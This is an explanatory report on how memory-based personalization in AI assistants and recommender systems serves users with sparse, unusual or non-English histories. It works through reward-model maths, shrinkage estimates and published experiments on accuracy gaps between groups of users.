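# How personalized AI serves users with little or unusual history

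## How assistants use a person's history, and what counts as being served worse

History-based personalization means adapting a system's responses to a person by using records of that person's earlier interactions. Search engines, advertisers and online shops did this long before chat assistants existed. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini now do it too. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* describes a setting that personalizes replies more "the more you use it". A person who rarely uses an assistant would then benefit less. People with unusual preferences, and people who write in a language other than the one that dominates the training data, might also benefit less, for other reasons. The questions are whether these people receive systematically worse service and what baseline to compare it with.

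Suppose two people ask for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. One is a surveyor in Leeds who has chatted with the assistant in English every day for a year. His stored chats include the landlord's name and an earlier complaint about the same boiler, and they show that he cuts every draft to half a page. The other is a nurse in Bologna on her second visit. She writes in Italian, her second language after Tigrinya, and her one earlier chat was about bus times. The surveyor gets a letter he can send with few changes, while the nurse gets a standard letter with gaps to fill in. Her letter might be worse because the assistant has so little information about her, because the model writes Italian less well than English, or because she wants a kind of letter that few people want. More chats would supply the missing facts but wouldn't improve the model's Italian.

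### From stored chats to an answer

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, because its parameters, the numbers set during training, normally stay the same while people chat with it. Information about the surveyor instead carries over through memory, the part of an assistant that stores facts or past conversations and brings them into later ones.

Some of what memory holds is explicit, such as a user's statement "I'm vegetarian". The rest is implicit, and the system has to infer it from the wording of chats, from details such as occupation, or from behaviour. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this inference. A user complains that an explanation of quantum computing is too theoretical. The record also shows that the user has an MBA and some years in consulting, and preferred practical tips to history in answers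 about Japan and public speaking. The system should conclude that the user likes practical explanations in general. Asked about blockchain, it should then favour a comparison with a shared notebook over a definition full of cryptographic terms. All the clues in this example support the same conclusion, whereas the nurse's chat about buses doesn't suggest any particular one.

Once a system has a record of a user's conversations, it can condense the record or search it. Condensing summarizes hundreds of conversations in a short profile, which loses detail. Searching keeps the conversations intact and retrieves relevant passages when the user asks a question. Neither method can supply a fact the user never mentioned.

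In the last step, the assistant uses the material to answer. Guan and colleagues group the methods by how they represent the user's preferences: as text in the prompt, a vector (a list of numbers that encodes the user), a small set of parameters trained for that user alone, or a personal database or workflow. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, finds prompts attractive where storing parameters for every user is infeasible, but argues that they change surface behaviour more easily than they change the underlying reasoning. The methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe for their products mostly add context to the prompt, selected for each conversation.

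### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory more than once. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the April 2024 version was a list of facts, saved mainly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 the company added "dreaming", a background process that synthesizes information from many past chats. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* covered the June 2026 release of the current version, which relies on that process and also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one.

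According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved facts, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve the answer, and does not search all of these sources for every reply. In an example from OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a remark about liking Thai food may shape a later lunch suggestion. Users can read and correct a summary of what memory contains, but the summary leaves some of it out, and the list of sources under a reply may not include everything that shaped it.

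Until 2026, Claude's memory was a summary that the system wrote after conversations ended. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the replacement, a set of short files, one per topic, that Claude adds to during the chat and the user can open, edit or delete. Users on paid plans can also have Claude search their old chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls this retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. By default, Claude stores nothing on health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Even a daily user with a long history may therefore have to mention her gluten allergy each time she wants a recipe, unless she switches sensitive topics on.

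With the user's permission, Google's Personal Intelligence draws on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube as well as earlier Gemini chats. Google renamed the feature that uses earlier chats from "past chats" to "memory" in the spring of 2026 (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, writes that one person's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. The system therefore searches for relevant items and adds a selection to the model's input. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on a coming trip, it finds the booking in recent emails and uses past restaurant reservations as a guide to the user's taste. A newer screen sorts the remembered details into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets users correct them. Google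 officially offers it only in English, to adult subscribers in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

Gemini, like ChatGPT, first checks whether personal material would help. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a check on whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could be useful for the answer. If the surveyor and the nurse both ask how a heat pump works, his year of chats may add nothing. Any gap that history causes between them will therefore be larger for some requests than for others, and an average over all requests can hide it.

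### Reward models and the average user

A model has a default way of answering before it uses any personal record, and this default comes largely from training on human comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good a response is, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

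The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a 50% probability, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

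The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the person choosing. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Bradley–Terry fits this with a lead of about 0.4 points for the direct answer, since sigmoid(0.4) is roughly 0.6. Training the language model to raise its score then pushes it towards direct answers for everybody, including the 40%. A single score cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split, because both give a lead of zero. Gârbacea also says that such a reward model cannot distinguish unanimity from an even split, but that is too strong, because unanimous choices would produce a very large lead.

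A personalized reward model scores a response for a given user. In the version that Guan and colleagues set out, each response has a rating on several dimensions, such as technical detail and brevity, and each user has a stance on each dimension between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly in favour). The user's score for a response is the sum of stance times rating:

R(user, response) = stance₁ × rating₁ + stance₂ × rating₂ + …

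Suppose response a is rated 0.9 for technical detail and 0.2 for brevity, and response b is rated 0.3 and 0.8. An engineer with stances of 0.8 and −0.1 on those attributes scores the responses at 0.70 and 0.16. Someone in a hurry, with stances of −0.5 and 0.9, scores them at −0.27 and 0.57. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the engineer has a 63% chance of preferring response a, and the hurried reader has a 30% chance. The ratings are the same for both people, so the difference comes entirely from their stances. Guan and colleagues note that most work in the field also holds a person's stances fixed across situations, although the same person may want a professional tone for a technical question and a warm one in casual talk.

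The system doesn't know a new user's stances. The difficulty of serving a user about whom the system has little or no data is called the cold start problem. The system fills the gaps with its prior, which is what it assumes about a user before seeing that user's own data. The prior is usually the population average, so a newcomer gets roughly the treatment that everyone got before personalization. How well it suits her depends on how close she is to the average.

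### Four groups that overlap

Newcomers have a short record because they have just started using the assistant. A new user with common tastes who writes in English may get good answers from the first day, since the assistant's default assumptions happen to fit him. If he comes back daily, he stops being a newcomer within weeks. A person's record can also predate her use of the assistant. Someone who opens Gemini for the first time and connects fifteen years of Gmail is new to the product, but the system already has plenty of material on her.

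Infrequent users may have had an account for years and still have little history. A man who opens the assistant every April to ask about his tax return has four or five conversations on file, all on that subject and most out of date. Waiting helps him less than it helps a newcomer, because his record grows slowly and ages in the meantime. Both users have a sparse history, meaning too few recorded interactions to estimate their preferences well.

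An atypical user is a person whose preferences or behaviour lie far from the average of the people the system learned from. Such a person can have a long history with the system. For example, a translator of medieval charters who has worked with an assistant every day for two years may have given it ample evidence that they want every doubtful reading flagged and don't want the prose smoothed. The model may still do this poorly because few people in the training data wanted the same thing.

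Users of non-dominant languages may be average in every other respect. A shopkeeper in Addis Ababa who chats daily in Amharic about stock, suppliers and football has a long history and ordinary preferences, but the model was trained on far less Amharic than English. The group is defined by language, not nationality, so an Ethiopian engineer who writes only in English is outside it.

The nurse in Bologna belongs to at least two groups, so comparing her with the surveyor would not show which membership causes her to be served worse. To find out, researchers have to vary one thing at a time, for example by asking the same model the same question in the same language, first with ten past conversations and then with none.

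### Worse than whom, worse than what

A user is served worse when alignment quality is lower. Alignment quality is how well responses fit what that particular user wants and needs, including how accurate, useful and safe they are for that user. A letter that pleases the nurse but misstates Italian tenancy law has low alignment quality because the nurse also needs the letter to be accurate.

Her alignment quality can be low compared with what other users of the same system get. It can also be low compared with what she herself would get from that system without personalization. The two comparisons can come out differently, as some invented scores show, with 100 as a perfect fit:

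| User | Without personalization | With personalization | Own gain | Points behind the regular user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular user, common preferences | 70 | 80 | +10 | 0 |
| Newcomer, empty record | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Newcomer, one misread chat | 70 | 64 | −6 | 16 |
| Atypical user, ample history | 55 | 68 | +13 | 12 |
| Regular user, non-dominant language | 58 | 68 | +10 | 12 |

The newcomer with no history falls ten points behind the regular user because personalization improves the regular user's answers and leaves hers the same as they would be with it turned off. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* is a small real example. The yearly recap requires a minimum amount of conversation, so newcomers don't get one, but they wouldn't have had one without memory either.

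A nearly empty record is riskier than an empty one, since the system may read too much into the little it has. Venkatachary describes Gemini recommending only running socks to a user who asked about socks, because the user had a marathon coming up. The atypical user in the table gains the most from personalization but still trails. The Amharic speaker's twelve-point shortfall is the same before and after personalization, so memory did not cause it.

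The easier comparison is between the replies the same user gets with and without personalization. Google gives some Gemini users a "Try without personalization" option that regenerates a reply without the personal material. OpenAI published pairs of replies with and without memory alongside its 2026 update. Asked what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography, ChatGPT without memory returned a general checklist of parts and compatibility rules. With memory, it started from the user's own camera, housing and flash units and named one trigger to buy. The gain looks real, although OpenAI chose the example, and a newcomer might have got much the same advice by spending a minute typing in the same equipment.

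OpenAI's evaluations of memory test whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows known preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. All three depend on the user having a history, so a system could improve on each of them while the gap between how well it serves the surveyor and the nurse widened.

Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes users with minority preferences better off without making the majority worse off. This claim compares each person's result only with what that person had before, and it holds only if the system correctly infers what each person wants. Even then, the gap between users can matter. If the surveyor and the nurse were applying for the same flat, a better letter for the surveyor would lower the nurse's chances, even though her own letter was no worse than before.

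## How accuracy depends on the amount of history

A system that has seen one chat from a newcomer can rely on that chat, assume she is an average user, or combine the two. A standard result in statistics gives the best combination and shows which newcomers lose most from a short history.

### Weighing a person's own data against the average

Suppose an assistant has to guess how long a letter a user wants. Her true preference is θ, and preferences across the population have mean μ and variance τ², so a large τ² means that people differ a lot from one another. The assistant never observes θ directly, but it has n observations, such as the lengths of drafts she accepted, and each equals θ plus random noise with variance σ². σ² is large if she accepts a short letter on Monday and a long one on Friday for reasons unrelated to her general taste.

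Averaging her n observations gives x̄, whose noise has variance σ²/n. The assistant then mixes x̄ with the population mean:

estimate = w·x̄ + (1 − w)·μ

Let d be the distance between her preference and the mean. The expected squared error for this user is

(1 − w)²d² + w²σ²/n.

The first term is the error from treating her as more ordinary than she is, and the second is the error from relying on a small sample. There is no cross term because the noise averages to zero.

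The assistant doesn't know d, so it has to choose the weight w that works best over the whole population. The average of d² over the population is τ², which leaves (1 − w)²τ² + w²σ²/n to minimize. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − w)τ² = wσ²/n, and therefore

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²).

With no observations, the weight on the user's own data is zero and the estimate is the prior. As n grows, the weight approaches one. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for pulling one person's estimate towards the population average, more strongly when that person has less data. If preferences and noise both follow normal distributions, no other estimate has a lower average squared error.

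In a numerical example, the mean preferred length is 300 words, the standard deviation between people is 100 words, and the standard deviation of the noise is 200 words. In units of 100 words, τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, so w = n/(n + 4). A user who wants 500 words has d = 2. The assistant's guess for her averages only 340 words after one observation and 480 after 36.

| Observations | Weight on own data | Error at d = 0 | Error at d = 1 | Error at d = 2 | Error from own data alone |
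|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | no estimate |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

After one observation, the typical error is about 165 words for the 500-word user and 40 words for a perfectly average user, a 17-fold difference in squared error. After 36 observations, the typical errors are 36 and 30 words. A short history therefore mainly hurts unusual users. The prior already serves ordinary newcomers well, so they gain little from a longer record.

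Because τ² = 1, the column for d = 1 also gives the average error over the whole population. The error falls quickly and then levels off. The first four observations remove half of the initial error, while the 24 observations after the twelfth remove only 15% of it. In general, it takes σ²/τ² observations to halve the error, so the curve flattens later when behaviour is noisy or people are similar.

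An average user does worse with a few observations than with none, because personal data only adds noise to a guess that was already right. Using the population mean alone gives an error of d², so by the error formula, personal data helps a user only if d² > τ²σ²/(nτ² + 2σ²). With one observation in the letter example, this means d > 0.67, and about half of a normal population is closer to the mean than that. Their error rises by at most 0.16, while the others improve enough to bring the average error down from 1 to 0.8. Gârbacea's claim that personalization makes nobody worse off does not hold here, even though the assistant uses the best available weight.

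Would an unusual newcomer do better if the assistant dropped the prior and used only her own data? Her error would then be σ²/n, however unusual she is. Shrinkage beats this while (1 − w)²d² + w²σ²/n < σ²/n. Substituting the formula for w reduces the condition to

d² < 2τ² + σ²/n.

With one observation the limit is d = 2.45, and only about 1.4% of a normal population lies beyond it. The 500-word user is inside the limit, so shrinkage reduces her error, from 4.00 to 2.72. With 36 observations the limit falls to 1.45. Roughly 15% of people, including her, are then outside it, but shrinkage adds only 0.02 to her error. Shrinkage is therefore seldom the problem for an unusual new user, who needs more data or a prior closer to people like her.

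### The same people with shortened histories

Researchers can isolate the effect of history by varying how much of a person's record a model receives while keeping the test questions fixed. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model that had to assign news articles to one of 15 categories, using pairs of articles and categories from each user's past. The 49 test users had 220 pairs on average, and the experiment kept only each user's earliest 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32.

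All the methods in the comparison ran on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model much weaker than today's assistants. One baseline was tuned for the task but not for any user. Retrieval added the most relevant past record to the prompt. OPPU trained a private set of 4.19 million parameters for each user, while PerFit trained a shift in the model's internal representations for each user. LINEUP, the paper's own method, learns 32 reusable adjustments from other users. A person's history helps select four of them, and training then fits only eight numbers for that person.

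| Accuracy (%) | 1 record | 4 records | 16 records | 32 records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Retrieval | 75.0 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 81.7 |
| PerFit | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| OPPU | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| LINEUP | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.2 |

With a full history, every method beat the baseline. With a single record, retrieval scored three points below the baseline and PerFit scored ten points below. Retrieval overtook the baseline only at 32 records, and PerFit needed more than that. A new user of either method would have been better off without personalization. This is worse than in the letter example, where a single observation still lowered the average error, and it suggests that these methods give too much weight to a short history.

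LINEUP avoided the early loss. It estimates very little from the person's own record and takes the rest from patterns learned from 274 other users, which amounts to a better prior. Sui and colleagues' mathematical analysis of the last fitting step contains the same trade-off as the shrinkage formula. Fitting to the individual helps when the correction the person needs is larger than the noise in estimating it.

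LINEUP's accuracy barely changed between one record and 16. Its macro-F1, which counts all 15 categories equally however rare, rose much more, from 0.560 with one record to 0.621 with the full history. The extra records probably helped most with the less common categories.

On a second task, writing news headlines, LINEUP's score barely changed with more history. It scored 0.219 with one record and 0.222 with eight, on a measure of word overlap with the real headline, and further records added nothing. The model without personalization scored 0.186. A single old headline can hardly reveal enough about a person to explain the gain from 0.186 to 0.219. Most of that gain more likely came from the parts of LINEUP trained on other people's data, so the result is weak evidence that a system can learn someone's taste from one example.

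This design limits what the results can show about real newcomers. The researchers took users with long records and hid most of each record, so the sample leaves out people who rarely use a system. They kept the earliest part of each record, so the shorter histories also contained older data.

*Aplaud* (2026) also reports lower accuracy for users with less history. Its method trains a small set of parameters for each user, and the experiment cut every user's training data from 100% to 10%. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.3% on one dataset and from 79.4% to 69.1% on another, dropping faster below roughly 30%. At 10%, the personalized model scored lower than a model without personalization on both datasets. Because the cuts were percentages, a heavy user could still have more data at 10% than a light user had at 100%.

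Methods that put history in the prompt differ in that most of their gain comes at the very start. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, varied how many past items their system retrieved for each request. The largest improvement came between zero items and one, and each further item added less. However, the system picked that first item for its relevance from the user's whole record. When a person's record contains only one item, the system has nothing to choose from, and the item may be unrelated to her request, just as the nurse's chat about buses would not have helped with her letter.

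*PersonaFactor* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar curve for long answers to questions about art, lifestyle and society. Another language model judged whether each answer covered the aspects that mattered to the user. Scores rose quickly with the first few history items and then levelled off, with small ups and downs. The same pattern appeared with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B.

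In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 0.33 without any history and 0.42 with the ten most relevant items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, scored 0.49 without history and 0.65 with it. The stronger model gained more from history, so better models will not necessarily shrink the gap between users with and without a history.

PersonaFactor adds a list of 13 general reasons why an answer may suit someone, such as that it fits their existing knowledge or respects their budget. For each request, the system picks the reasons that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the history. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.42 to 0.44, and the advantage over plain retrieval on that model was clearest when the history was short. Like LINEUP, the method compensates for missing personal data with structure learned from many other people.

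### Different people with short and long histories

Studies that compare different people show more directly who is served worse, but those people may differ in more than the length of their records. *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) splits its test users into those with at most three past interactions and those with more. Its system, LRPRec, uses a language model to pick a user's next film, game or musical item from 20 candidates, one of which is correct. LRPRec condenses the user's past choices into a vector and adds it to instructions that all users share.

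Across all users, this personalization raised the share of correct picks from 45.0% to 49.5% for films, from 50.7% to 54.1% for games and from 46.1% to 50.2% for music. It improved accuracy on all three datasets even for users with three or fewer interactions, though users with more interactions gained more.

It is less clear how much of that difference personalization caused. Zheng and colleagues compared both groups with the same baseline, the non-personalized system's score over all users. If people with short histories are harder to predict even without personalization, they would show a smaller improvement over this baseline even if personalization helped both groups equally. Comparing each group with its own non-personalized score would show how much personalization helped that group.

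A language model also has general knowledge that a conventional recommender lacks, which can make up for some of the missing history. In *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested this on Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict how many stars a user would give a product. They grouped users by how many interactions each had in the training data, from one to ten, and compared language models with three conventional deep-learning recommenders.

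For users with up to five interactions, a three-billion-parameter Llama model with no training for the task generally had smaller errors than the conventional systems. Above five interactions, the conventional systems generally did better. A smaller Llama model that the researchers trained for the task generally outperformed the conventional systems at every history length, by a larger margin at five or fewer interactions. A language model's training text already includes information about products such as guitar straps, while conventional recommenders have to learn from interactions what a guitar strap is for and who tends to like it.

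This advantage depends on how errors are measured. The comparison by history length used the average absolute error, in stars. In the overall results for musical instruments, the untrained Llama model had a lower average absolute error (0.56) than DIRECT, one of the conventional systems (0.63). But its squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, was higher (1.09, compared with 0.73). The Llama model was close more often but made larger misses. The shrinkage example suggests that large misses fall mostly on unusual people, and an average absolute error can hide those misses.

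*LLMAR* (2026) shows a similar contrast between datasets. On sparse industrial data, its language-model recommender found 54.8% more of the right items in its top ten than a conventional system did. On MovieLens-1M, a dense collection of film ratings, the conventional system did slightly better. The datasets also differ in subject and amount of text, so the contrast can't be attributed to history length alone.

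### Inactive users of recommender systems

Recommender researchers studied inactive users before chat assistants had memory. Many recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from the choices of people with similar records. Active users supply a disproportionate share of those records. An inactive user may get worse recommendations both because the system has little data on her and because the patterns it applies to her come largely from other kinds of people.

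In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the accuracy gap between active and inactive users on Amazon purchases of beauty products, groceries and health products. They counted the 5% of users with the most interactions as active and the other 95% as inactive. Only about 4% to 6% of users had 20 or more interactions in the training data.

Li and colleagues tested four recommenders on three datasets, and in all twelve combinations the active group got more accurate recommendations than other users. The main ranking score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the items a person bought appear nearer the top of the list. The gap was widest for a neural recommender on groceries, where active users averaged 68.3 and the rest 36.1, and the narrowest gap was 17.7 points. When the top group was defined by the highest price a person had ever paid instead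 of by activity, the widest gap shrank from 32.2 points to 14.4.

The second measure, F1, exaggerates the difference. It combines the share of the ten recommendations that the person bought with the share of the person's purchases that were on the list. Someone with one purchase in the test data can score at most 18%, because even if the list includes that purchase, the other nine recommendations count as wrong. Active users have more purchases in the test data, so they can score higher. On groceries they averaged 36% with the neural recommender, twice the maximum for a user with one test purchase. The ranking score is better evidence because it adjusts for the number of purchases, though someone with several purchases mixed in with 100 random items still has more chances of having one ranked near the top.

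Li and colleagues also tried re-ranking the recommendations under a constraint that limited the F1 gap between the groups. For the neural recommender on groceries, the ranking score rose from 36.1 to 39.2 for the inactive majority and fell from 68.3 to 50.0 for the active group. The average over all users improved slightly, but about six-sevenths of the reduction in the gap came from worse recommendations for active users.

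*Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rahmani et al., 2022) reproduced this work and tested how far the results depend on the kind of product, the underlying recommender and the way users are grouped. The choice of who counts as advantaged strongly affected how well the re-ranking worked and which recommenders it improved. An inactive-user penalty measured on one system is therefore hard to apply to another.

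Part of the penalty for having little history can come from how a recommender is trained. Recommenders commonly learn by comparing items a user chose with a sample of items she didn't choose, called negatives. Xuan (2023), in *On User-side Fairness in Negative Sampling for Recommender Systems*, found that current sampling methods gave active users more accurate recommendations than inactive ones, and that the size of the gap depended on how unevenly users contributed data. Sampling more negatives for each chosen item generally helped active users but sometimes made recommendations worse for inactive users. Using fewer negatives for inactive users than for active ones narrowed the gap and gave better results than using the same ratio for everyone.

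Users with less history sometimes get more accurate recommendations. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found this in most of their tests in *Do Loyal Users Enjoy Better Recommendations?* They ran five recommenders on ten years of data from MovieLens, Yelp and two Amazon categories, music and electronics. They divided users at the median number of interactions, hid each user's last interaction and checked whether it appeared among the top ten recommendations. On MovieLens, Yelp and Amazon music, all five systems did better for the half with fewer interactions. On Amazon electronics, three did, and the other two were systems that take into account the order of a user's interactions.

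Several differences in design could explain why this result contradicts the one from 2021. Ji and colleagues tested every user on one hidden item, which removes the problem of unequal ceilings. They compared halves of the population instead of the top 5% with the rest, and ranked the hidden item against the whole catalogue instead of 100 random items. Heavy users may also have already bought or watched the obvious choices, which would make their last interaction harder to guess. The study included few real newcomers, because it required at least five or ten interactions on Yelp and Amazon, and every MovieLens user had rated at least 20 films. On Yelp, the lighter half averaged about 12 interactions and the heavier half 48. The shrinkage formula would predict only a modest penalty for most people with histories of those lengths.

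The formula also treats a person's preference as fixed and every observation as equally informative. Ji and colleagues suspect that old interactions make recommendations less accurate because interests change, and their data on timing fit this. All five systems served both heavy and light users better when their previous interaction was recent. On Yelp, the more recently active half of users had last interacted an average of 12.5 days before the test, and the other half 283 days before. If assistants behave the same way, then for the man who asks about his tax return every April, the year since his last conversation may be a bigger problem than having only five conversations on file.

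## Users whose preferences are rare

Even two years of daily chats may not be enough for a personalized reward model to learn that the translator of medieval charters wants every doubtful reading flagged. The model describes everyone with largely the same parameters, and common preferences mostly shape them. According to the shrinkage formula, two years should be plenty, because a long enough history removes almost all the error for anyone, but the formula assumes that each person's preference is estimated separately and can take any value.

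### Why common preferences dominate training

Developers train a personalized reward model by minimizing one total over all users and all their comparisons:

total loss = Σ over users Σ over comparisons −log sigmoid(score of chosen response − score of rejected response).

The model computes each score from the response and information about the user. Each comparison's effect on the parameters is weighted by one minus the probability that the model currently gives to the user's actual choice. The weight is 0.05 for a choice given 95% probability and 0.95 for a choice given 5%.

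Suppose 100 users each make 20 comparisons between a formal and a casual answer, and 85 always choose the formal one while 15 always choose the casual one. The model represents the formal answer's lead for user u as c + d, where c is shared by all users and d is specific to u. Both start at zero, so each comparison has a force of 0.5. The majority pushes c up and the minority pushes it down, which leaves a net upward force of (85 − 15) × 20 × 0.5 = 700. The force on a minority user's d is 20 × 0.5 = 10. At the start of training, c therefore moves 70 times as fast as d, and in the wrong direction for the minority. If each user made 200 comparisons, both forces would be ten times as large and the ratio would still be 70.

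Longer training would correct this. As the model's errors on the minority's comparisons grow, those comparisons influence training more, and d can eventually outweigh c. Minimizing the total loss does not require failing these users. But a model that fits every choice also fits the noise, so developers usually stop training early or penalize large personal terms, which may leave the corrections for unusual users incomplete.

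Some methods also limit which preferences the model can represent. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) scores responses with a few shared functions learned from all users, and gives each user a set of non-negative weights on these functions that add up to one. Suppose every shared function scores a smooth translation between 0.2 and 0.9 higher than a rough, literal one. Any weighted average of them will also score the smooth one higher, by a margin in that range. The model will therefore get the choice of the charter translator, who prefers the literal version, wrong even after ten thousand comparisons, because more history only helps it find the best of the available weights.

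LoRe averages each user's loss before summing across users, so a person with 500 comparisons counts no more than one with five. However, 85 people with one taste still outweigh 15 with another.

Rare combinations of common tastes are easier to serve than rare tastes. Gârbacea points out that a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If 40% of people hold the minority view on each and the three are independent, 6.4% are in the minority on all three and only 21.6% are in the majority on all three. A model with separate shared functions for formality, detail and style can learn each from many people and combine them for the 6.4%. It has far fewer people to learn from when the taste itself is rare, such as wanting doubtful readings flagged.

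Researchers noticed the same problem earlier in recommender systems. In *All the Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (2018), Ekstrand and colleagues found that recommendation accuracy differed between demographic groups in two datasets, and that the larger group did not always get the better service. In *Fighting Mainstream Bias in Recommender Systems via Local Fine Tuning* (2022), Zhu and Caverlee studied taste directly. They used "mainstream bias" to mean recommenders' tendency to serve people with common tastes better than people with niche ones. To reduce this bias, they adjusted the shared model for each user with data from similar users.

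### Measuring accuracy by support rate

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested whether personalized reward models have this bias. They compared accuracy with each user's support rate, which is how common the user's preference pattern is among the people in the training data. To calculate it, they took each comparison a user had made and checked whether every other user would have made the same choice:

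support rate = number of agreements / (number of the user's comparisons × number of other users).

With 20 comparisons and 99 other users there are 1,980 checks. If 1,188 of them show agreement, the support rate is 60%.

The first of Zhao and colleagues' two datasets, Personal-LLM, has eight responses to each prompt, each scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of weights on those models. For each prompt, the response with the user's highest weighted score counts as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. The researchers created 100 such users, gave each 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing, and defined the 15 with the lowest support rates as the minority.

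The second dataset, DSP, has answers in five styles. Of 500 simulated users, 60% always prefer the academic style and 25% the business style. The minority is split evenly among the literary, entertainment and plain styles, with 5% each. Here the support rate is the share of users who prefer the same style.

The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which each model correctly predicted the user's choice. The shared model uses no information about the user. VPL condenses a user's past choices into a vector, GPO predicts new choices from earlier ones, and P-RLHF learns a separate vector for each user. The last three rows show methods that start from a personalized model and are meant to reduce the gap.

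| Accuracy (%) | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Penalty on unequal results | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| Reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
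| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

On Personal-LLM, VPL was no more accurate than chance for minority users, and GPO was wrong about two-thirds of the time. An accuracy that far below 50% suggests that GPO was applying other people's preferences to these users. Both personalized methods were less accurate for minority users than the model that used no information about individual users.

VPL and GPO seem to have learned little more on DSP than which styles are popular. A model that ranked the five styles by popularity, in the same order for everyone, would be right on 25% of minority comparisons and about 93% of majority comparisons. VPL and GPO scored 31% and 34% on minority comparisons, close to the shared model's result.

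P-RLHF did much better, which shows that the bias depends heavily on the method, but it was still 19 points less accurate for the minority on Personal-LLM. For users whose support rate was ten points lower, accuracy tended to be about five points lower with P-RLHF and eight points lower with GPO.

### How far the users are simulated

Every user in these experiments is artificial, and many have nearly the same tastes. On Personal-LLM, Zhao and colleagues drew the weights with a setting that, according to Bose and colleagues, makes each user closely follow one of the ten reward models. The 100 users therefore have only about ten distinct tastes, each shared by roughly ten users. The 15 minority users probably have about two of these tastes between them. They count as a minority because their reward models disagree with most of the others, not because few users share them. On DSP, the 75 minority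 users are copies of three types.

The simulated users also never contradict themselves, while real people often do. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models at once, rated each conversation and then ranked them. A person's highest-rated conversation also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials. Twenty comparisons from a real user with rare tastes would therefore contain less information than twenty from a simulated one.

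When a language model plays individual users, it is least reliable about what separates one person from another, which is what a study of rare preferences needs to measure. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it rank the same conversations. Its combined rankings closely matched those of the participants as a whole, but it picked an individual's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. PAFO's results are good evidence that personalized training can favour common tastes, but they don't show how large the gap is among real users.

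### Training specialists and combining them

PAFO's remedy starts with a P-RLHF model trained on all users. This model serves as the specialist for the majority, since the majority's data dominates its training. Further training on minority data alone produces a specialist for each minority group. A final model, the student, starts as a copy of one minority specialist and trains on all users, learning from the specialist for each user's group.

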